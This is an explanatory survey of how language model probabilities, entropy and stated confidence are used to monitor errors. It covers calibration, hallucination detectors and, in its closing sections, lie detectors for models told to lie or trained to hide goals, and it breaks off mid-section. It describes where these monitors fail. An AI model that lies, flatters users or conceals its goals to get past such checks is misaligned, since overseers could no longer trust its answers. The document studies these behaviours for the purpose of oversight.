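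Averaging over tokens can also hide doubt about a fact, because most tokens in a sentence follow from grammar or from the words before them. If the key fact in a 20-token sentence is a year, and the token for the year has a probability of 0.5 while the other 19 have 0.99, the average logprob still corresponds to a probability of 0.96 per token.

To measure confidence in the claim itself, Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 responses to each question and reduce each to a short answer, often with the help of another model. The confidence is the share of responses that give the most common answer. This works however the responses are worded, but it requires 50 responses instead of one reading of the logprobs.

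The probability of a fixed string depends on the prompt before it. Kim and Kang asked models for their best guess at a question and the probability that it was right. They then computed each guess's average token probability after that prompt and again after the question alone. The mean was 0.73 with the original prompt and 0.15 with the question alone. Models probably tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability however confident the model is in its content.

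In the coin and dice prompts of Toney-Wails and Wails, an answer's probability doesn't concern correctness, because every face of a die is a valid answer. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek gave valid answers to all ten of the study's games of chance and random choices. Stating that the die was fair should have moved the probability of "4" towards one in six, but it fell only from 0.96 to 0.92 for GPT-4.1 and rose from 0.30 to 0.59 for DeepSeek. When DeepSeek was asked to pick a playing card at random, the probability of its chosen card went from 0.6 to 0.994, where a fair draw gives 0.019. The smaller shifts may be noise, but an overseer couldn't read any of these probabilities as doubt about a fact.

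### How post-training changes calibration

A base model has had only its initial training on text. Developers then use post-training to make it a useful assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of responses people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also described calibration getting worse after post-training.

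The two kinds of training reward different probabilities. Suppose answer A is right in 60% of cases that look alike to the model, answer B is right in the rest, and the model gives A a probability of $q$. Initial training minimises the average surprisal of the correct answer:

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.6$, the calibrated value. If training instead gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, the expected reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. Training then pushes the model to choose A every time, and its probabilities no longer reflect the 40% chance that B is correct.

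Nakkiran and colleagues extend the first half of this reasoning from tokens to meanings. If a base model had 70% confidence in its answers to some set of questions but got only 60% right, shifting probability away from those answers would lower its training loss. Training should already have made this easy improvement, provided the model can roughly predict its answer from the question. They ran over 650 evaluations on several model families, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those under a billion parameters, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models were also poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned in writing first, which fits the theory, since a model usually can't predict the result before working through the problem.

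Calibration also differed across three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. It stayed fairly good after further training on example answers, which uses the same loss as initial training. Adding direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, made it much worse. This is only one family of models, but the result suggests that the training objective worsens calibration, rather than post-training in general.

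Some of the miscalibration is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed their RLHF model by raising the temperature to 2.5 when computing probabilities. With two options, this turns a probability of 0.98 into 0.83 and leaves the order of the options unchanged. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature can't fix. Models also differ in how much correction they need. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), exam answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

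### Entropy over long outputs

Correctness is hard to define for a story or a long essay, but there is a version of calibration that doesn't need it. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare a model's average surprisal at its own text with its average surprisal at text by people. With $\hat p$ for the model and $p^*$ for human writing, the model is entropy calibrated if

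$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}\,[-\ln \hat p(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\,[-\ln \hat p(y)]$$

The left side is the model's entropy over whole texts, and the right side is its log loss, which measures how well the model predicts real text.

Cao and colleagues had base models continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of their own text kept rising. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate, because a model occasionally samples an odd token, which becomes part of its input and makes the next prediction less certain.

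Doubling a model's size would reduce its calibration error by about 3% on prose and 19% on code, according to the fitted trend. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered the models' entropy but made them worse at predicting human text. It left the largest models with too little entropy, though the pattern differed between model families.

An overseer who flags every token above a fixed entropy would therefore flag more and more of a base model's output as it got longer, even if the later claims were no more doubtful than the early ones. It would be fairer to compare each token's entropy with the model's usual entropy at the same position in similar text.

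### Stated confidence against computed confidence

If post-training distorts the probabilities, asking the model how sure it is might work better. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on five chatbots with questions about trivia (TriviaQA), science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the ECE (lower is better) for two of the chatbots.

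| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, share of ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, share of ten sampled answers | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
| Claude 1, stated with one guess | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 |
| Claude 1, stated with four guesses | 0.075 | 0.151 | 0.372 |

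Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, with a probability for each, cut the error by roughly half or more. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychology finding that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. Claude 1 gained less, and with a single guess its stated confidence was slightly worse than sampling on two of the three sets.

Tian and colleagues didn't use logprobs, because many of the chatbots did not provide them, so their result does not show that stated confidence is better than logprobs, though people often cite it as evidence of this. They estimated the probabilities from ten samples, after grouping answers with the same meaning. The small number of samples probably did not cause the poor calibration, since doubling it made no meaningful difference for ChatGPT. Stated confidence was mostly better at matching the actual level of accuracy, not at ranking answers by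 how likely they were to be correct. On a measure of ranking, GPT-4's sampled probabilities and the confidence it stated for a single guess scored similarly on trivia (0.950 and 0.937) and science (0.820 and 0.843). Stated confidence was clearly better only on misconceptions (0.622 against 0.462). A model may repeat a popular error in every sample and still give it a lower rating when asked.

Kim and Kang used token probabilities from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B from 2026. They kept the answers and grading fixed and changed only the prompt used to read the probability. The figures are averages over the five models and four sets of questions.

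| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token probabilities were better than stated confidence at identifying errors when measured after the prompt that produced the answer, but worse when measured after the bare question. This may explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. Although the two ECE values are nearly identical, token probabilities were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. Kim and Kang recommend measuring the probability and setting any threshold in the prompt where the overseer will use them. They did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

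Stated confidence also had faults. Kim and Kang inserted various answers into the model's reply and let it write only the probability. The model gave a correct answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and using a different accepted form of a correct answer changed its confidence by 0.11. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer slightly more confidence than another model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also found that a chatbot is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer attributed to the user.

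*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews work in which models stated probabilities for several candidate answers, with the probabilities adding up to 1. This improved calibration on several question sets with a limited range of answers, but worsened it for the small model Qwen3-4B on olympiad mathematics.

### Training that rewards honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers. One approach uses a proper scoring rule, which is a reward that is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. A simple one is

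$$R = 1 - (c - y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to $c$ is $2(p - c)$, so the best choice is $c = p$. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.76 on average by stating 0.6, and 0.64 by stating 0.95. Grading that only counts correct answers would reward both statements equally.

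*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewards justified confidence and penalises confident errors. After this training, the model stated low confidence for most of its errors. An analysis of its internal states suggested that the training had mainly improved how the model put an existing uncertainty signal into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this interpretation. The models' internal states contained a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, but it lay in a direction almost unrelated to the one that governed stated confidence. Adjusting the internal states during generation so that stated confidence followed the estimate lowered calibration error for every model in the study.

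*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence numbers that the model produces. If a model states 0.95 in almost every attempt, training seldom gets to reward 0.6, even when 0.6 would be more suitable. Rewarding the stated number also does not constrain the token probabilities of the answer itself. A model could learn to state a well-calibrated 0.6 while the tokens of its answer have a probability of 0.99, so an overseer has to test the two measures separately.

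### Hedging and faithfulness

Chatbots seldom give a number unless someone asks. They express doubt in words, and words can disagree with the distribution in both directions: "certainly" when the model is nearly split, or "I think" out of habit when one answer has almost all the probability. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure of the mismatch. For a response with $n$ assertions,

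$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A} \lvert \text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A) \rvert$$

The decisiveness of an assertion, dec, is how probable it would seem to someone who had read only the response. The confidence, conf, is the share of 20 newly sampled answers that do not contradict it. Another language model judges both, and the faithfulness is 1 − |dec − conf|. If a model writes "The bridge is safe" and 11 of 20 new answers do not contradict it, the decisiveness is 1, the confidence is 0.55 and the faithfulness is 0.55. "The bridge is probably safe", with a decisiveness of 0.7, would score 0.85. The score does not depend on whether the bridge is safe.

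Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on factual questions. They averaged the scores so that all levels of confidence counted equally, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5. With ordinary instructions, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express doubt where appropriate raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one set of questions, but most scores barely changed. The models hedged more often, but their hedges were only weakly related to their confidence. They hedged some answers that they gave consistently and firmly stated others that they gave inconsistently.

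*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, and most models again did poorly. Prompts that told a model to reflect on its own certainty improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Methods that match confidence to accuracy sometimes reduced faithfulness, because the two goals can conflict. For example, a model that gives the same answer 95% of the time but is right 60% of the time should say "probably" to be well calibrated, but "almost certainly" to describe its distribution faithfully.

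Both studies measure confidence by resampling rather than from logprobs. Liu and colleagues report that other measures of uncertainty matched the models' wording poorly in early trials, so they used agreement between samples for the main experiments. That choice probably made the models look more faithful than another measure would have. The low scores are therefore more convincing, but they don't show how well the wording tracks token probabilities.

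In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues fine-tuned a model on responses whose hedges matched how consistent its sampled answers were. Yona and colleagues (2026) see two problems with this kind of training. The model's knowledge changes during training, so the hedges in the examples go out of date. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name. Readers are another source of error because, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), they differ widely in how much doubt they read into the same phrase.

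### When a distribution reveals hidden hesitation

These results do show that a model can word an answer confidently even when its probability is divided among several answers. In the 2024 tests, the models stated everything firmly, but even the best of them had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on questions about obscure subjects. An overseer who read only the answers would have seen no sign of this uncertainty.

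Uncertainty is easier to measure in some forms of answer than in others. If the answer is one token, such as a letter or "yes", an overseer can compare its probability with the runner-up's, as long as both are read in the prompt that produced the answer. If the answer is free text, someone has to check whether the alternatives that were nearly chosen make a different claim or just word the same one differently. For these answers, P(True) or a set of samples grouped by meaning is a better guide than the average logprob.

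A split between two contradictory claims is a good reason to check an answer, but a sharp distribution is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. It can mean that the model knows the answer, that post-training has lowered the probability of the alternatives, or that the model has learned something false. Yona and colleagues call errors of the last kind "honest mistakes", and better reporting of uncertainty can't expose them because the model isn't uncertain. A probability of 0.98 is therefore a reason to skip the check only if the same model, with the same kind of prompt, has been right about 98% of the time on similar questions.

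## Detecting errors from entropy during generation

Language models sometimes make plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Several teams have built monitors that use the spread of a model's probabilities to flag these statements so that a person or a search engine can check them. Some monitors need ten complete answers to the same question, while others need only the distribution at a single token. They can score one answer, one name within an answer, or a whole category of questions.

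### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to catch errors that they call confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model may give the correct answer, the protein variant KRAS G12C, in one run and KRAS G12D in the next. Their method has three steps:

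1. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. A second model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The monitor computes the entropy over the groups, where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of group $c$ given the question $x$:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

An overseer with logprobs can compute each group's probability from the probabilities of its answers. An overseer without them can estimate it from the group's share of the ten answers. Suppose ten answers about sotorasib are all worded differently, and six say G12C, three say G12D and one names another protein. The semantic entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats. Without grouping, the entropy is 2.30 nats because all ten strings differ. It would still be 2.30 if all ten said G12C, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

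Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with six open models on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and arithmetic. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). Counting the answers in each group worked about as well as using their logprobs, so an overseer who sees only text can use the method too. Either way, the overseer has to generate ten extra answers and compare them.

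Grouping can itself cause errors. One model, asked when a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The monitor put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Correct answers can also differ in substance. Kadavath and colleagues measured entropy over 200 sampled answers per question without grouping, and judged it an unreliable sign of knowledge because larger models wrote many different correct programs for the same task. Grouping those by meaning would require checking whether two programs do the same thing.

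### Scoring a single answer

Cheaper monitors use the distributions that a model computes anyway while it writes one answer. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, compute the entropy production rate (EPR), which is the average entropy over all $n$ tokens, using only the $K$ most likely candidates at each position:

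$$\text{EPR} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,j} \log_2 p_{k,j}$$

Here $p_{k,j}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely token at position $j$. The main tests used 15 logprobs per token, but detection stopped improving at about eight to ten. For one model, the tokens outside the top ten typically had a combined probability below 0.0001.

An average entropy can hide a single uncertain token, just as an average logprob can. Moslonka and colleagues therefore also trained a weighted version that uses the highest value at each rank as well as the average, and gives each rank its own weight. They fitted the weights on trivia answers that another model had labelled right or wrong.

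The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) of Villani and colleagues combines the average with the maximum in a different way. It begins with a reference set of token entropies from earlier answers, preferably correct ones. If $F(z)$ is the share of these entropies that are no higher than $z$, the score for a new answer is

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F(\text{mean entropy}) \times F(\text{maximum entropy})}$$

If an answer's mean entropy is higher than 70% of the reference values and its maximum is higher than 99% of them, its score is √(0.70 × 0.99) = 0.83. Percentiles put scores from different models on a common scale. A version whose reference set includes all earlier answers, right or wrong, did about as well, so the method doesn't need labels.

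Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only one position, the first token of the answer's content. They skip spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", take the 100 most likely tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and compute

$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

An entropy of 0.83 nats gives a confidence of 0.82, and an entropy of 0.11 nats gives 0.98. The idea is that the first token of a short factual answer often determines which name or number the model gives.

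Each of these papers compared its monitor with a method based on repeated sampling. The CES rows below are averages of the published results over eight sets of questions.

| Monitor | What it uses | AUROC | AUROC of repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR, four models | 15 logprobs per token | 0.746 to 0.814 | 0.701 to 0.811 |
| Weighted EPR, four models | The same, plus labelled answers for training | 0.820 to 0.858 | 0.701 to 0.811 |
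| CES, Llama-3-8B | Entropy of every token | 0.665 | 0.637 |
| CES, GPT-4o-mini | Entropy of every token | 0.678 | 0.578 |
| First-token confidence, three models | 100 most likely tokens at one position | 0.820 | 0.793 |

The EPR results are for TriviaQA, and the repeated-sampling method there is SelfCheckGPT, which tests whether ten further answers are consistent with the first. For CES, the method is semantic entropy. Gabriel and Wang used the share of ten samples that agreed in meaning with the original answer, on TriviaQA and another trivia set, PopQA.

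On short factual questions, reading the probabilities of one answer works about as well as sampling ten more answers. The evidence that it works better is weaker. First-token confidence had a statistically significant advantage in only three of six comparisons. The semantic entropy scores in the CES rows are also far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported, so the results depend heavily on the choice of models and questions.

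The saving in computation is clearer. Moslonka and colleagues needed about 80 microseconds to compute a score, compared with at least ten seconds for SelfCheckGPT. First-token confidence requires generating one answer instead of eleven, and the answers don't have to be grouped.

The more elaborate formulas add less. For the two models in the table, CES beats the plain average entropy by only about 0.005. Villani and colleagues also built the reference set from the same 500 answers they used to measure detection, although this probably matters little for the version without labels.

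They prove that the error rates of CES fall exponentially as answers get longer, if token entropies within an answer are independent. This bound is very weak for answers of the length they tested. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 256-token answer and a threshold 0.1 nats above the usual mean, it guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is below about 96%.

The weighted EPR lost accuracy on new questions. After training on TriviaQA, it scored between 0.648 and 0.732 on another question set, WebQuestions. It scored higher, between 0.818 and 0.936, at detecting whether a model had answered questions about a company's annual report with or without the relevant pages, but that test had only 50 questions, all about one report. Moslonka and colleagues add that the method can count uncertainty about phrasing as uncertainty about facts, especially at the start of an answer.

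### Long answers and named entities

In a long answer, a model makes many more choices that have nothing to do with facts. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether monitors could find the invented names, dates and citations in such answers, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each entity's score was that of its highest-scoring token. The table gives the AUROC for both model sizes.

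| Method | Short trivia answers | Long factual answers | Long medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
| Classifier on the hidden state | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.87 |

A monitor based on token entropy finds only about 30% of the invented entities in the long factual answers when it wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. The classifier finds about 60% at the same rate of false alarms. This suggests that a model's internal state holds information about errors that its output probabilities do not, but the comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the entropy score had no training. Another model with access to web search produced the labels. In a check with planted errors, that model found 81% of them and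 wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities, so noise in the labels probably lowers every score in the two right-hand columns.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, found that scores based on single tokens flag far too much correct text. They divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units of meaning, such as a date or a place name, of which 15% were false. Surprisal and entropy, computed from Llama3-8B's probabilities, both had an AUROC of only 0.57. At the threshold that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, entropy caught 86% of the false units, but only 17% of the units it flagged were false, compared with 15% if units were picked at random. Out of 1,000 units, it would flag about 760, and about 630 of those would be correct.

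Names have high surprisal and entropy even when they are right, because many other names could have fit in the same place. Surprisal also tends to be high in the first few words of a sentence and lower towards the end, but false units were most common in the last six words (36%) and rare in the first six (9%). The best of the five methods tested, Focus, uses only important words and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words to later ones that depend on them. It reached an AUROC of 0.78, but 62% of the units it flagged were correct.

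ChatGPT wrote the biographies and 17 other models scored them, so the scores measure how surprising the text was to a different model. These figures therefore do not show how well a model's probabilities reveal its own errors. Obeso and colleagues had each model score its own answers, which is closer to how a monitor would work. Their entropy results were better than 0.57 but well below those for short answers.

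### Estimating accuracy over a whole domain

An operator may care more about which kinds of question a model handles badly than about whether one answer is wrong. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tested a monitor for this purpose. It reduces the entropies in each answer to a few statistics, such as the mean, maximum and spread, and a small classifier turns these into a probability that the answer is correct. The monitor then averages these probabilities over all the answers in a domain to estimate the model's accuracy there.

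The experiments used ten sets of mathematics and science questions and nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, with 20 logprobs per token. In one test, the classifier was trained on only two of the sets, one easy and one very hard, and then used to estimate accuracy on the other eight. The average error was between 3 and 15 percentage points, depending on the model. For eight of the nine models, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at least 0.90. Training on two sets of medium difficulty gave errors of 9 to 19 points, so the training set needs to include both many questions the model gets right and many it gets wrong.

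The monitor could estimate a domain's accuracy well even when it was barely better than chance at identifying which answers were wrong, because errors in individual predictions cancel out in an average. Suppose a classifier gives every answer in an easy domain a 0.8 probability of being correct and every answer in a hard domain 0.3. If those are the true accuracies, both domain estimates are perfect, but the classifier's AUROC within each domain is only 0.5. Entropy that is too noisy to support a decision about one answer may therefore still help an operator find domains where the model makes many errors.

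A simpler method, which counts an answer as correct if its maximum entropy is below a threshold, had a smaller typical error over all combinations of training sets (8 points against 13). Unlike the simpler method, the classifier can also learn from graded scores, which open-ended conversations require. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested this on real user requests in 11 categories, with another model's ratings as the target. For four models, the predicted and actual ratings of the categories correlated at between 0.79 and 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero.

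Monitors that worked on mathematics and science did not always work on conversations. The correlation for Ministral-3B was 0.98 on mathematics and science but −0.22 on conversations. An operator would have to check the monitor separately for each model and type of use, and retrain it after changing the temperature or the prompt format. The conversation test also measured only how well the monitor reproduced another model's ratings, which may be wrong.

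### Surprisal minus entropy

It is tempting to subtract each token's entropy $H$ from its surprisal $s$ and treat a large total as a sign of trouble. But if the model samples from its own distribution, the difference averages zero whether or not the text is true, because entropy is the expected surprisal of a token drawn from that distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[s - H] = \sum_i p_i(-\ln p_i) - H = H - H = 0$$

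In the bridge example, model A has an entropy of 0.83 nats. If "other" is a single token, a token's surprisal minus this entropy is −0.18 for "safe", −0.01 for "unsafe" and 2.39 for "other". The average of these differences, weighted by the tokens' probabilities of 0.52, 0.44 and 0.04, is zero apart from rounding. The calculation does not use the actual condition of the bridge.

The same holds at every later token, so the running total behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. It can move far from zero by chance, mostly where the distributions are spread out. If a model gets stuck repeating a phrase with near certainty, surprisal and entropy are both close to zero, and the total hardly moves.

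The result depends on sampling from the same distribution that the entropy describes. With greedy decoding, the surprisal is never higher than the entropy, so the average of surprisal minus entropy is zero or negative. For text from another source, this average can be positive or negative. It can then help identify where the text came from, but it doesn't establish whether the text is correct.

*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation and illustrates it with a simulation. The monitor added up the differences and raised an alarm when the total left a fixed band. It raised alarms on 63% of healthy token streams but only 42% of streams in which the model was stuck in a confident loop. The simulation used 100 artificial streams of each type, designed to isolate the mechanism, so the percentages are not estimates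 of how the monitor would perform on real text.

Their alternative combines rises in entropy with a direct test for repeated phrases. It caught every loop in the simulation and raised no alarms on healthy streams, but the loops contained the kind of repetition it tests for. On 100 real mathematics problems, a small reasoning model seldom repeated itself word for word and more often failed by running out of tokens before finishing. After tuning, about 60% of the alarms were on solutions that failed, while 38% of all solutions failed.

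A follow-up by Ettifouri and colleagues, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (2026), used a revised monitor to make the model go back and rewrite suspicious passages. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4% on one problem set but did not improve on a harder one.

### Confident errors

A model can be as confident in a false answer as in a true one. Suppose the bridge is unsafe and model B gives "safe" a probability of 0.98. The entropy is 0.11 nats, the same as if the bridge were safe and B gave the same probabilities. In about 82% of sets of ten samples, all ten would say "safe", giving a semantic entropy of 0. If a false answer and a true one have the same distributions, any score computed from those distributions is the same for both, so no threshold can separate them.

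Such errors can arise when the training data contain a common misconception or when a model makes the same reasoning mistake every time. Farquhar and colleagues say semantic entropy is not meant to detect either kind. But *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found confident errors, with high probability and low semantic entropy, even on questions the model had the knowledge to answer correctly.

*HACK* (2025) found that, among errors on questions where the model knew the answer, between 9% and 43% were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. High certainty meant certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. A stricter threshold would catch more of these errors but also flag more correct answers, many of which had low certainty. The percentages exclude questions the model did not know the answer to, so the share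 among all errors may be different.

Low entropy can also accompany an answer that makes no factual claim. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to decline unanswerable questions say "I don't know" with low entropy, as they do well-known facts. An overseer can recognise these refusals by reading the text. Citations are a more serious problem because the usual relation between entropy and error was reversed for them. The low-entropy citations were the less reliable ones, so each citation has to be looked up.

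An overseer who checks only high-entropy answers won't find out how many confident errors get through. To estimate that number, the overseer also has to check a random sample of low-entropy answers against outside evidence.

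## Lying and deliberate underperformance

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts a model's false answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly in an ordinary prompt. For example, GPT-3.5 said "New York City" when told to lie about the capital of France. That counts as a lie because the model says "Paris" without that instruction. If it had also got the ordinary question wrong, the false answer would be an error.

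Monitors that look for uncertainty are poorly suited to detecting lies, because a model can lie without being uncertain. After an instruction to lie, a false answer is the natural continuation of the text, so the model can produce it with high probability and low entropy.

The definition does not require an intention to deceive. In the version published in 2024, Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the model must have an incentive to say something false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, requires that the model believe its statement to be false in the same conversation where it makes the statement. A model trained to say that the sky is green is mistaken, not lying, if the training changed what it believes. It also isn't lying if it learned to produce "green" as a reflex, without representing the claim as false. Nobody can look up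 a model's beliefs, so every test of a lie detector depends on indirect evidence about them.

### Asking unrelated questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues built a detector on the guess that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently from one that has just told the truth. The version that uses logprobs has four steps:

1. The overseer takes a conversation that may contain a lie and adds a yes-or-no question to the end.
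2. The overseer reads the logprobs of "yes" and "no" as the model's reply and takes the difference, $d_i = \ln p_i(\text{yes}) - \ln p_i(\text{no})$.
3. The overseer removes the question, restores the conversation to its earlier state, and repeats the procedure with the next one, for 48 questions in all.
4. A logistic classifier combines the 48 differences into a probability that the model lied:

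$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + \sum_i w_i d_i)}}$$

The weights $w_i$ were trained on 1,792 conversations in which GPT-3.5 lied or told the truth as instructed. The questions are always the same and have nothing to do with the suspected lie, so the overseer doesn't need to know the truth about the subject. Twenty-four are about lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?". Ten are about facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 have no clear answer. One asks the model to pick randomly between yes and no, and another is in an invented language.

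Asking "Did you just lie?" did not work, because GPT-3.5 never admitted to lying. A question can still be useful even if most liars deny everything. The post *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*, by one of the paper's authors, describes a quick check on one set of conversations. When asked whether the previous statement was accurate, the lying model said "yes" 73% of the time and the honest model 95%. A "yes" is therefore only 1.3 times as likely from the honest model, though the post calls it strong evidence of honesty. A "no" is stronger evidence, since it is 5.4 times as likely from the lying model. The classifier can add up many weak signs like these.

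The main detector in the paper used only the text of the replies. Logprobs make it more sensitive because a lie can change a probability without changing the reply. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the most likely reply is still "yes", but the difference $d_i$ falls from 2.20 to 0.41. The table shows the AUROC for separating lies from honest answers when a detector used only one group of questions. All of the detectors were trained only on GPT-3.5's instructed lies.

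| Lies to detect | Questions about lying, text | Questions about lying, logprobs | Ambiguous questions, text | Ambiguous questions, logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies, as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lies about one topic only | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Lies told to achieve a goal, such as a sale | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
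| Instructed lies by other models | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Models fine-tuned to lie | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Logprobs helped most when the lies differed from those in training but the model was still GPT-3.5. For lies about a single topic, the text of the replies to ambiguous questions was almost useless for telling lies from truths, while the logprobs of those replies separated them nearly perfectly. In a few cases, the text worked slightly better than the logprobs.

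The detector seems to measure a model's current readiness to lie rather than whether its answers are false. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the estimated probability of a lie stayed low. They also found that the detector's output correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next replies. The detector raised false alarms when a prompt told the model to lie but the model had not yet done so, and it missed lies if a later instruction told the model to be truthful from then on. Readiness to lie usually accompanied a lie in these experiments, but it doesn't have to.

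An overseer also has to choose a score above which to raise an alarm. A single threshold worked for many of the experiments, but others needed a different one, and finding it requires conversations already labelled as honest or not.

### Models trained to hide something

A model that someone has told to lie may be a poor substitute for one that learned in training to conceal a goal. Cooney and colleagues compared the two cases with four detectors:

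- The logprob classifier follows Pacchiardi and colleagues, with 50 unrelated questions.
- The Apollo probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state while it writes its answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state at the model's reply to the question "did you lie?".
- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the written reasoning and the answer and rates how sure it is that the model lied.

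They trained the first three separately for each model they tested. They then set each alarm threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

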